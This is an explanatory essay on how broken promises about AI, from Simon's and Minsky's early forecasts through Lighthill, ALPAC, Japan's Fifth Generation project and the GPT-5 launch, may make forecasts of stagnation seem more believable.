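# Overpromising about AI and the credibility it gives to forecasts of stagnation

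## How a broken promise could make a forecast of stagnation more believable

An overpromise about artificial intelligence (AI) is a public claim about what AI does, or will do by some date, that turns out false, late or misleading. Most overpromises come from boosters, the people and organisations that publicly promote AI's abilities or prospects out of conviction or self-interest. Boosters have set dates for the arrival of thinking machines, driverless cars and machines as generally intelligent as people, and many of those dates passed without the machines arriving. In December 2025, MIT Technology Review called 2025 a year "of reckoning" and accused the heads of the top AI companies of making promises they could not keep.

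Critics of AI often cite broken promises as evidence that AI has stopped improving or soon will. A stall forecast is a prediction that AI capabilities will stop improving, or improve far more slowly, for years. People also call this a plateau, or say that AI is hitting a wall. The open question is whether broken promises make such forecasts more believable than the evidence warrants and lead people to dismiss real advances.

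In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) looks back on a career in speech technology and recalls that many researchers in the 1990s thought natural conversation with machines was a few years away, and kept saying so every year for decades. In 2005 Matthew Paul Thomas collected the public predictions Bill Gates had made since 1997. At various times, Gates had predicted that speech recognition would become mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 or 2015. Meeting the expectations of the 1990s took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology. Somebody who stopped believing the forecasts in 2000 was therefore right about the dates and the methods, and would have been wrong only to conclude that natural conversation with machines was impossible.

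AI as a whole has not stalled. As of December 2026, the strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Pieraccini's essay is mostly about illusions, but he still describes the technology as "real, powerful and improving every month".

### Four links

The proposed connection between broken promises and belief in a plateau runs like this:

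1. A booster makes a promise about AI.
2. The promise fails.
3. The audience trusts boosters less.
4. Because of that distrust, the audience believes a stall forecast or dismisses a real advance.

This explanation makes four claims: someone made a promise, it failed, the failure reduced trust, and the distrust made a forecast of stagnation more believable. Evidence for one claim does little to support the next. Establishing the promise requires the speaker's dated words, because memory is a poor guide. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, note that people commonly redefine what they once expected to fit how things turned out. Establishing the failure requires an outcome to compare with those words. Showing that the failure reduced trust requires some comparison between people who encountered it and people who did not. The last claim is the hardest to establish, because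 a person may believe in a plateau after looking at the results and seeing little improvement, not because they distrust boosters.

### Why boosters promise

Sociologists of technological expectations explain the first link well. They hold that a promise has effects in the present, whatever happens later. Nerlich (2017) quotes a founding article of the field on how expectations help in "attracting the interest of necessary allies", including investors, regulators and users. Joly, in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, describes the mechanism. A new technology needs money, rules and willing users long before it works well, and it competes for them with both older and other new technologies. Its promoters name an urgent problem and present themselves as holding the solution, and backers have to believe them before the promoters deliver anything.

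Belief can then help make the promise come true, since the money pays for the research. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) applies this idea to two essays from late 2024, one by Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, and one by Dario Amodei, head of its rival Anthropic. Altman wrote of a coming leap in prosperity, and Amodei of defeating most diseases and doubling the human lifespan, but neither essay announced a product or a technical finding. On Barkett's account, visions like these bring a firm investment, talent and legitimacy. Barkett analyses only the texts and says the method cannot show whether they persuaded readers.

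The practice is as old as the field's name. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) recount in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 as a provocative label to attract attention and funding for a summer workshop.

Little keeps promises in check, if Brown and Michael are right about biotechnology. Entrepreneurs gain at once from a rising share price, while the harm from a later failure falls mostly on investors, patients and public bodies. By then the entrepreneurs have moved on to another speculative field. This account can make overpromising sound more cynical than it is. Pieraccini admits to having been "one of the people making the promises", and remembers the period with both fondness and embarrassment. The AI researcher Roger Schank made a similar admission at a 1984 panel, which McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published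 as *The Dark Ages of AI*. Ten years earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had warned him against promising too much, and Schank had replied that the problems were fun and would probably be solved within ten years. "It's been ten years," Schank told the panel. "I haven't done them."

### How a promise fails

The system Schank promised did not arrive by the date he gave. A miss like this is a reason to doubt a booster's sense of timing, but it doesn't settle whether the goal is sound or whether the speaker was honest.

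A staged demonstration, in which editing, scripting or hidden human help makes a system look more capable than it is, does a different kind of damage. Viewers who find out learn that the system lacked the ability they thought they saw, or had less of it at the time, and they have reason to doubt the presenter's other claims.

Another kind of overpromise is the misdescribed result, where researchers or a company achieve something real and describe it as something bigger. LaCroix and colleagues think the vocabulary of AI encourages this. Words such as "agent", "reasoning" and "alignment" have a narrow technical meaning and a rich everyday one, so a speaker can benefit from the everyday meaning and fall back on the technical one when somebody objects. One of their examples is a well-known paper on chain-of-thought prompting, a technique that gets a language model to write out intermediate steps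 before its answer. The paper's title says that the technique "elicits reasoning", though in the text its authors leave open whether the network is actually reasoning. Examples like this are open to dispute. LaCroix and colleagues grant that "agent", for instance, has a long and legitimate technical history, and they do not require that anyone means to deceive. Still, a claim with two meanings seldom fails clearly, because a critic who reads it in the everyday sense will count it as broken while a booster who reads it in the technical sense will count it as kept.

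Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, uses "deep hype" for promises of civilisational change set so far into an undefined future that nobody can check them now. The main example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Belsunces Gonçalves also argues that broad promises recover from disappointment more easily than promises about a narrow product, such as a form of insulin, because promoters can rebrand a broad promise or shift what they expect from it. If so, the second link is weakest for the grandest claims about AI, and the failed promises that people remember will tend to be specific ones, with a year or a product attached.

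### From a miss to distrust

The third link is usually called the cry-wolf effect, in which people trust or respond to a source's warnings or claims less because earlier ones proved false. In the fable, nobody listens to the boy when the wolf does come.

People already make this accusation about AI. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull The Plug, Jones (2026) directs it at AI company staff who warn that the technology could wipe out humanity. Jones sees these warnings as a way to advertise the technology's power, and cites earlier alarms about jobs as a reason to distrust the new ones. The article shows that the argument is in circulation, but we would need measurements to know how many readers have lost trust, and in whom.

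There are reasons to expect promoters to lose some credibility when they break a promise. Joly writes that a promise's credibility depends partly on the promoter's past activity and network of supporters. A poor record should matter more when the audience has little else to judge by, and Barkett thinks this is true of AI because almost no one outside a few firms can tell what the newest systems can do. The damage can also spread. Joly writes that when gene therapy failed to deliver, social scientists and the US Food and Drug Administration began to question the promise of biotechnology as a whole.

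But audiences also have ways of excusing a broken promise. The best known is the hype cycle, a curve from the consultancy Gartner in which every new technology rises to a peak of inflated expectations, falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recovers. Joly objects that the curve makes disappointment look natural, so nobody has to answer for the promises that led to it. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, uses the curve this way, describing the backlash against AI spending as a reality check that every major technology cycle needs. A reader who accepts this view can see a promise fail without thinking less of the people who made it.

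The best evidence on how an old disappointment affects people's expectations of new technologies comes from Brown and Michael's interviews about xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or tissue into people. In the early 1990s it had seemed close, and one British company expected clinical trials in 1996. The interviewees gave similar accounts of early promise and later disappointment, but they disagreed about whether newer fields such as stem cells would go the same way. A kidney surgeon who had been through the earlier disappointment expected stem cells to progress quite quickly, arguing that putting a pig's kidney into a person goes against basic biology and using stem cells does not. A biotechnology researcher predicted that stem cells would run into the "same brick walls", and attributed the pressure to hype to the search for funding.

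Brown and Michael found that people close to the primary research tended to apply the lesson of the earlier disappointment to the new field. People further away, including those who might one day use the treatments, were more likely to treat the new field as different. This fits poorly with the four-link story, which is usually about a disillusioned general public. Brown and Michael call their material a small snapshot, and a kidney patient has reasons to stay hopeful that don't apply to a newspaper reader deciding what to think about AI. Still, the interviews show that one disappointment doesn't automatically discredit the next promise.

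Some critics want the distrust to grow. Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, argues that hype is a problem less because it is inaccurate than because it gathers power and resources for the AI industry, and recommends undermining the legitimacy of those who spread it. This may well be a sensible way to contest that power. But if the cry-wolf effect is real, the public will also ignore these people when they report something true.

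### From distrust to a plateau

People who believe AI has stalled may mean its capability or its payoff, and the two need to be separated before asking whether distrust leads to that belief. A capability gain means that an AI system can do something earlier systems could not, whether or not anyone profits from it. The payoff is the measurable economic benefit of using AI, and it can lag behind capability for years. Strictly speaking, a stall forecast is about capability, although much of the gloom about AI is about payoff.

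The investor mood of late 2026 is of the second sort, because it concerns spending and returns. Stringham cites Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, in which a record net 38 percent said that companies were investing too much in AI, and 52 percent expected at least one of the biggest builders of AI infrastructure to announce spending cuts within six months. A fund manager can hold these opinions and still expect next year's systems to be much better than this year's. *Beyond the AI hype*, a guide for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations, sensibly treats the question of whether valuations are sustainable separately from the question of whether AI is improving or merely getting better at taking tests.

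In practice the one leads to the other, as Schank described at the 1984 panel. He said large companies were setting up AI groups, many of them staffed by people who had read a book on the subject. He expected the groups to produce less than their employers hoped, and the company presidents to complain about AI to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, possibly even if AI could produce things and only needed more years. Schank thought the views of big business mattered, and those of the press and the general public did not, because business influenced what was "in" and "out" in government. So "the audience" in the third and fourth links may be a fairly small group of people with budgets.

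Fear of an AI winter, a period in which funding for and interest in AI fall sharply after disappointed expectations, prompted that panel. Drew McDermott, who opened the discussion, described a worst case in which every startup fails, large companies lose interest and researchers hurriedly rename their projects to keep their grants. McDermott did not think this very likely. A winter is different from a stall forecast, which is a prediction about what machines will be able to do. Either can occur without the other, but each can also make the other more likely. Joly recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank that collapses because people predicted its collapse. Similarly, if enough funders believe that AI has stopped improving and withdraw, they may slow its progress.

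The release of OpenAI's model GPT-5 in August 2025 provides a small example of the fourth link. Bloomberg Government's opinion piece *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* begins with Altman's claims that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and his talk of being "scared" of what GPT-5 could do. It then moves from the disappointing launch to a loss of faith in AGI and talk of a plateau, covering all four links in a single column.

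People can also come to believe a forecast of stagnation without losing trust in boosters. Karpf, in *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism*, compares the launch of GPT-5 with that of Apple's Vision Pro headset, which was very impressive beside a rival headset but a huge disappointment beside what boosters had promised for a year. On this account, the promise raises the standard of comparison, so a real advance looks like a failure even to people who trust boosters as much as they ever did. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, compares GPT-5 with earlier models instead. Many had hoped for a leap like those that came with GPT-3 and GPT-4, and GPT-5 "seemed to be just fine". A smaller step than the previous ones is some evidence of slowing, whatever anybody had promised. VentureBeat's *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk* blames the people who judged the model.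 It says that mostly casual users went by surface flaws, and pundits then declared that progress had hit a wall. All these explanations predict the same disappointed commentary soon after the launch, so telling them apart takes evidence about how people respond to the same product after different promises.

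## The first AI researchers' predictions and their later use against the field

The best-known overpromises about AI date from the field's first fifteen years. Critics were quoting them against the field by 1965, two years before the first deadline passed, and people still do. Most of the quotations are accurate, but some leave out a qualification that was in the original, and one may be made up.

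### What Simon, Good and Minsky predicted

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a talk at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. It presented joint work with Allen Newell, which they published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. In the same period, he predicted, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, one would write music that critics found to have real aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. He added that the world already had "machines that think, that learn and that create", and that in a "visible future", for which he gave no date, they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human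 mind.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the talk at length, including Simon's evidence. One program had learned to tell apart the letters O and A, and another found proofs of theorems. One computer designed small electric motors, one played fair checkers, and several knew the rudiments of chess. Simon warned his audience that the successful examples were "still very few", but he extrapolated from them.

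The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov over six games. AI's recent proofs of long-open conjectures satisfy the prediction about mathematics on any reasonable reading, but they came nearly sixty years after the deadline, though a lower bar for "important" could give an earlier date. The music prediction has no agreed test, and Simon could already cite a "competent judge" who found one computer's compositions aesthetically interesting. The prediction about psychology failed as worded. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974), the AI pioneer John McCarthy credited the field with getting psychologists to use models with complex internal data structures, which is a real influence but falls well short of "most theories".

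Some of Simon's contemporaries objected at once. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that the mathematician Richard Bellman thought it irresponsible to use words like "think" and "create" of machines without careful definitions. Simon and Newell replied that they had a duty to tell society's intellectual leaders about important developments only a decade away. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) describes the exchange. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page includes a recollection from someone who had read the papers behind the chess prediction and, knowing too much about chess, laughed at it.

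Luke Muehlhauser, working for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, tracked down the originals of many early forecasts and read them in context. The context matters most for Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) that Simon, in the surrounding passage, expected people to keep a comparative advantage in several kinds of work, including handling rough and irregular surroundings, some problem solving, and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting machines as generally capable as people.

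This reading of Simon is probably too generous. Comparative advantage depends on relative ability, so a surgeon who types faster than any typist still does better to hire one. Likewise, people could still do some jobs even if machines were able to do all of them, and Simon distinguished what would be true "technologically" from what would be true "economically". He therefore did not predict that people would have no work by 1980, but his claim that machines would be able to do every job by then was still wrong.

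In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines would set off an explosion in science by designing better machines. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that the twentieth century would see an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than the date he had given in 1962. None of these predictions came true in time.

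Marvin Minsky of MIT was more cautious at first. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. The word "may" meant the claim could not strictly be proved wrong, though Minsky died in 2016 without seeing it happen. In 1967 he wrote more confidently that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain beyond machines, and "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, the deadline fell in the 1990s, when a computer had only just beaten the world chess champion. Even if the systems of 2026 fit Minsky's description, which is debatable, they are about three decades late.

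IEEE Spectrum's 2021 article *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* shortens Minsky's 1967 sentence, then immediately describes government funding drying up because AI was not living up to its hype. The shortened quotation is mostly fair to Minsky, but the sequence is more misleading. Funding fell in the early 1970s, when the generation he had allowed for his prediction had barely started, so the prediction's failure can't have been what disappointed the funders.

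### The *Life* magazine quotation

The most embarrassing quotation, and the least reliable, comes from an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot built at Stanford, which *Life* published in November 1970. Darrach quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in "from three to eight years". Minsky reportedly said it would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and would be a genius within months of learning to educate itself. According to Darrach, other researchers thought this timetable somewhat wishful and proposed fifteen years instead.

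Minsky denied having said this, wrote a long rebuttal, and in a later interview called it "made up". Muehlhauser gathers other complaints from histories of the field. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach described the robot Shakey hurrying from office to office, but Raphael said the team was changing computers during the visit and never demonstrated anything. The article also misspells Shakey's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". It describes Shakey as able to roam the moon for months without instructions, but according to the historian Daniel Crevier, the real machine "could barely negotiate straight corridors".

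Minsky may still have said something of the kind. The people complaining had reason to be embarrassed, and the 1967 sentence shows that he was an optimist. Minsky later remembered sharing McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him saying so is from 1981, and Muehlhauser did not know of a surviving copy of the rebuttal. Still, a quotation that the speaker denied, in an article with this many errors, is poor evidence of what he believed, though Muehlhauser found that it is commonly cited as an example of early hype. The 1967 sentence, which Minsky published himself, is better evidence for the claim that he promised too much.

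### From small problems to large ones

The early researchers' predictions were wrong partly because their programs worked. They expected that more of the same effort would solve harder versions of a task. Some expected far more. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, recalled that the first generation believed the essence of chess would be the essence of intelligent behaviour in general.

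Many of these programs worked by search. A game-playing program lists its own possible moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on. Suppose a toy game offers three choices at every turn, a game more like chess offers thirty, and a computer examines a million positions a second, far more than any machine of the 1950s could.

| Turns ahead | Positions with 3 choices | Positions with 30 choices | Time needed with 30 choices |
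|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 900 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 81 | 810,000 | under a second |
| 6 | 729 | 729 million | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 6,561 | 656 billion | 7.6 days |
| 10 | 59,049 | 590 trillion | almost 19 years |

The second game has ten times as many choices per turn, so after ten turns it has ten billion times as many positions. Making the computer a thousand times faster lets the program look only about two turns further ahead in the same time. Someone who had watched the program master the toy game would have learned almost nothing about its chances in the larger one.

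James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician whom Britain's Science Research Council asked to review AI, singled out the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1972), he wrote that the number of ways to group the items a program knows about grows explosively as the items increase. He said this growth had ruined hopes for automatic theorem proving by rapidly cancelling out the gains from more powerful computers.

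McCarthy replied that researchers had recognised the problem of combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He did admit that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general-purpose heuristics, which reduce the explosion by, for example, skipping branches that look unpromising. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) had argued that chess programs were still poor because every heuristic then available either threw out some good moves or left the risk of explosive growth in place. So the mistake was less about arithmetic than about assuming that good enough heuristics would be found on schedule. The early successes could not have revealed this mistake, because the problems were small enough to solve with or without heuristics. A program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw used heuristics to prove 38 of 52 theorems from a classic work of logic,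 and a rival program without heuristics proved all 52 in less than five minutes.

Machine translation failed to scale up for a different reason, the ambiguity of words. *Language and Machines* (1966) documents the problem. It is the report of ALPAC, a committee that advised the US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation. In a 1954 experiment on simple or selected text, a computer had produced sentences such as "Gasoline is prepared by chemical methods from crude oil." Ten years later, four systems translated a real Russian article on space biology. One rendered guinea pigs as "maritime piglets", and two left it unclear whether a plant in the experiment was an onion or a bow. The 1954 output was more readable, and the committee called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Choosing between the meanings of a word takes some grasp of the subject, which the easy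 sentences had hardly tested.

### The argument from broken promises

Dreyfus wrote his paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military. He opened it with Simon's four predictions and compared them with progress so far. The chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in 1960. In 1958 the three had written that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would give computers the problem-solving power they still lacked. By 1959 a philosopher was claiming that machines could already play good chess. Another admirer had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, around the year 300. Gelernter, who wrote the geometry program, had said in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving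 interesting theorems in number theory within three years. That deadline had passed by the time Dreyfus wrote.

Dreyfus kept careful records, and they held up. His standard was also fair, since he measured the field only against the expectations of people working in it.

Lighthill argued most openly from broken promises. He wrote his report in 1972 after two months of reading and correspondence, and the Science Research Council published it in 1973 with a section headed "Past Disappointments". Respected scientists had written to him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He answered that when people make such predictions, it may be wise to compare earlier ones with what happened. This seems a sound way to weigh a forecast. Lighthill conceded that it might be more appropriate to judge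 the research by its achievements than by early hopes. He also noted that the published claims had gone beyond what most researchers expected, and that those researchers were also embarrassed when the claims failed.

McCarthy accepted part of the charge. He wrote that some inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions with dates and been mistaken, and that their colleagues would be relieved if such people put their hopes "in a more guarded form". But he rejected the idea of a deadline for the whole field. Lighthill was disappointed that chess programs played only like experienced amateurs. McCarthy had bet that they would improve by 1978, but he did not think AI should count as a disappointment if they failed to reach master level by any particular date.

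The case made by the translation committee, ALPAC, by contrast, hardly depended on the broken promises, because it compared machines with human translators. People who read raw machine output in physics were 21 percent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Machine translation with human editing cost the US Air Force $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while another government service charged $16 per 1,000 English words for better work. There was also no shortage of translators. The government had spent some $20 million on machine translation and related subjects, but ALPAC concluded that nobody had yet achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect".

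Funding fell after both reports. According to a standard AI textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the US government cancelled all its funding for translation projects, and Britain ended support for AI research in all but two universities on the basis of Lighthill's report. The claim about the US is slightly overstated, because Nelson (1967), reporting in *Science*, still counted a small number of projects, including one at the CIA. The committee wanted the government to spend up to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, and a letter printed with the report mentions a fear that the report, read alone, might end support for that too. The fear was reasonable, because most funded research on language processing at the time was on full-scale machine translation (Hutchins 1996).

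The roboticist Hans Moravec, quoted by Garvey, gives the most direct testimony that researchers lost funding because they broke their promises. Moravec recalled that researchers had promised too much to ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and delivered much less. They felt unable to promise less in the next proposal than in the last one, "so they promised more". He said ARPA eventually felt duped and cut some contracts from two million dollars a year to almost nothing. If he is right, the broken promises did reduce trust among the people who controlled the budget. But Moravec was one participant looking back, and ARPA had another reason to cut, because the Mansfield Amendment required it to favour research tied to military missions. Historians also disagree about whether the later 1970s were a winter. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher, counts 1975 as the start of a boom.

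Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, attacked Dreyfus at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Papert mentions having been told that there was no point in refuting Dreyfus's charges against Simon, since other people really had made false claims about what AI had achieved. That reasoning excuses a critic's mistakes because someone else exaggerated. Papert was not a neutral witness, and Muehlhauser found that AI researchers often misrepresented what Dreyfus had written. Still, the remark is an early sign that a record of broken promises can lower the standard people set for criticism.

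### How the technical objections fared

To show that the missed predictions were more than delays, Dreyfus needed a theory of what the programs lacked. He observed that a chess player notices an undefended rook without first checking every piece. People also leave ambiguities open until they need to settle them, and they can tell what is essential to a problem from what is incidental. He argued that a program working through separate, explicit steps could do none of this. He concluded that digital computers could not handle everyday language or recognize varied patterns, and that they could make only limited progress in chess. Going further would require "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only prototype. He compared researchers who took their early results for progress towards human intelligence to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the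 moon.

Muehlhauser expected this critique to be weak but was impressed, and judged it largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. It was wrong about digital computers in general. Deep Blue was a digital computer, and by 2021, as IEEE Spectrum describes, neural networks running on digital chips were translating between dozens of languages in web browsers and recognising speech in voice assistants.

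Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus by arguing that "digital computer" in the paper often means one programmed with the techniques of the day. This defense has some merit, because Dreyfus quoted with approval Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, imagining a machine whose individual parts have no simple function of their own, which is a fair description of a neural network. But if Dreyfus meant only the techniques of the day, his statement that the boundary "is near" was about those techniques and gave no reason to expect the field to stop there.

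The translation committee's narrower forecast was right. The committee considered a sudden success very unlikely but did not rule it out, and it quoted Victor Yngve, an MIT researcher who was convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible some day.

Lighthill's technical case was also mostly sound. He observed that programs succeeded when they contained a great deal of detailed knowledge about a narrow subject, and failed when they were meant to be general. Expert systems, which apply hand-written rules taken from human specialists, became a commercial success in the next decade on much the same principle. He agreed with those who thought it unrealistic to expect general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge in the twentieth century, and he declined to speculate beyond it. He was less accurate on some details. Machine recognition of handwriting seemed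 to him "completely out of reach", but in the years after 1988 US banks adopted neural networks that recognised characters to process checks.

The critics' technical arguments were correct about particular methods or limited periods, but not as claims about what computers could ever do. The broken promises were good reason to doubt the predicted dates and the researchers who set them, but did not support any broader conclusion.

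### How common the optimism was

Simon, Good and Minsky were prominent, but not everyone shared their optimism. Muehlhauser concludes that the early hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that its extent is often exaggerated today. Shannon wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to win over John Pierce of Bell Labs, who later chaired the translation committee. Pierce asked "Will I live so long?" when Minsky offered to bet on what a computer would eventually do, and said he was "not at all converted".

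The best evidence on wider opinion is a 1972 survey in which 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when computers would reach the intelligence of an adult human. Twenty-seven percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said between 20 and 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50 (percentages are rounded). They were not asked how confident they were. Twenty years ran out in 1992 and fifty in 2022, so the most pessimistic answer, which was also the most common, proved the most accurate. Lighthill finished his report in 1972 too, and the letters he quoted, which forecast all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s, expressed a minority view.

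Collections of published forecasts give a different impression, and Muehlhauser's analysis of one of them suggests why. That collection held 65 individual forecasts of human-level AI or something like it, and about 70 percent came from three sources. The earliest AI scientists made five, a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s made 18, and a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012 supplied 23. The people who assembled the collection worked with an institute that had ties to both the futurists and the website that published most of the interviews, so they may have included the forecasts that were easiest for them to find. Most early papers on AI included no predicted dates, and researchers who expected a long wait had less reason to write about it.

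The misses also made researchers more careful. After about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the collection holds only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992. But people kept citing the old predictions. In 1983 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum quoted Simon and Newell to argue against the promises of a new AI boom, and *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, a page on the prediction-tracking website AGIRecord, lists the chess forecast as closed and incorrect. A record of missed dates may omit the 42 percent who, in 1972, expected to wait more than fifty years.

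## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the expert-system boom of the 1980s

The boom that Weizenbaum criticised in 1983 grew partly out of a plan by the Japanese government. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project called Fifth Generation Computer Systems and set up an institute in Tokyo, ICOT, to carry it out. Engineers counted computer generations by their components: vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits, then chips with very large numbers of circuits. MITI wanted the fifth generation to work on a different principle, drawing logical conclusions from stored knowledge with many processors working at once.

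### What Japan set out to build

*Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces Koichi Furukawa's account of the plan. Furukawa was a professor at Keio University. The planning committee specified a prototype with a thousand processors that would make between 100 million and one billion logical inferences a second. A typical workstation of the time made about 100,000, so the prototype would have to be one thousand to ten thousand times faster. The schedule allowed three years for basic technology, four for subsystems and three for the complete prototype.

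Programmers would write the software in a logic language. In most programming languages the programmer spells out the steps of a calculation. In a logic language the programmer states facts and rules, and the computer searches for an answer that follows from them. Here is a three-line program in Prolog, the language ICOT started with:

```
parent(aiko, ken).
parent(ken, yumi).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
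```

The first two lines give the facts that Aiko is a parent of Ken and that Ken is a parent of Yumi. The third line gives the rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. If a user asks who Aiko's grandchildren are, the computer puts Aiko in place of X, finds Aiko's child Ken, then finds Ken's child Yumi and gives her name as the answer. Each use of a fact or rule counts roughly as one inference. The computer can also use the same three lines to find Yumi's grandparents.

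Logic seemed to suit parallel hardware, because if Aiko had five children, five processors could each follow one of them. But Prolog had no built-in way to run and coordinate several processes at once, which Furukawa called a serious problem. ICOT therefore moved to a language in which a program picks one of the rules that could apply and discards the others, whereas Prolog goes back and tries the alternatives. This makes coordination much simpler, but a program that picks a childless daughter of Aiko will never find Yumi unless the programmer writes out the search by hand. Furukawa considered the new language the project's most important achievement, although it gave up automatic search, which was part of what had made logic programming attractive.

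The project cost about 8 billion yen in its first stage, 22 billion in its second and 25 billion in its third, which MITI extended by a year to March 1993. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put the total at 54.15 billion yen, or $416.54 million. This was modest for the industry, in which IBM alone spent about 370 billion yen on research and development in 1982.

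### What foreign advocates said about it

According to Furukawa, MITI wanted Japan to stop catching up with foreign computer makers and start contributing to science, and accepted that this was risky. Garvey notes that the plan included no commercial products. In an interview with Creative Computing (1984), the project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, described its purpose as basic technology. When asked about applications that the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had suggested, such as improving fishing fleets' catches and energy management, Fuchi thought it unrealistic to expect them within ten years.

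Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, gave an admiring keynote speech when Japan announced the project in 1981. He then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn of the danger it posed. In 1983 he and Pamela McCorduck made the case to a wider public in *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that knowledge was replacing material resources as the source of national wealth, and that Japan, which had few natural resources, had to dominate the knowledge industry. They concluded that the project was Japan's attempt to become "the dominant industrial power in the world". A passage in the same issue of *Creative Computing* compared intelligent machines to the cars of 1890, and claimed that they often reasoned as well as or better than the people who had instructed them.

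Garvey argues that Feigenbaum replaced promises about AI with the threat of Japanese competition. American funders had stopped believing AI researchers' promises in the early 1970s, but they might still pay to stop Japan from developing the technology first. Feigenbaum later said that the book had "a huge influence" in getting the US government's response started. Garvey is inferring a motive, and Feigenbaum may simply have believed what he wrote. Either way, the warning could persuade people who distrusted AI researchers, because Japan's record in cars and electronics was enough to make it credible.

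Some of the exaggeration came from Japan itself. MITI's term for the goal, "knowledge information processing", was vague enough to cover almost anything. The computer scientist Ehud Shapiro, reporting on a visit in 1982, described the aim as systems suited to the major computer applications of the next decade, which went well beyond basic research. Philip Treleaven, an admirer of the project, conceded in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (1992) that some of its estimates for speech processing had been too ambitious.

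### The programmes that answered Japan

Japan invited Britain to take part, but a British delegation to the 1981 conference concluded that Britain would do better to copy the Japanese approach at home. The result was the Alvey Programme, which ran from 1984 to 1990 and restored the AI funding that Britain had cut after Lighthill's report. In the United States, thirteen companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). The Defense Department's research agency, by then called DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. The size of that budget helped inspire a European programme, ESPRIT, with $1.5 billion over five years.

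Garvey gives Alvey's budget as $500 million, so the three government programmes totalled about $3 billion, roughly seven times what Japan spent. Not all of this was for AI. Alvey also funded chip design and software engineering, and MCC worked on chips too. Even so, Japan's rivals, fearing its plan, committed far more money than Japan did, and they did so before ICOT had built the machine.

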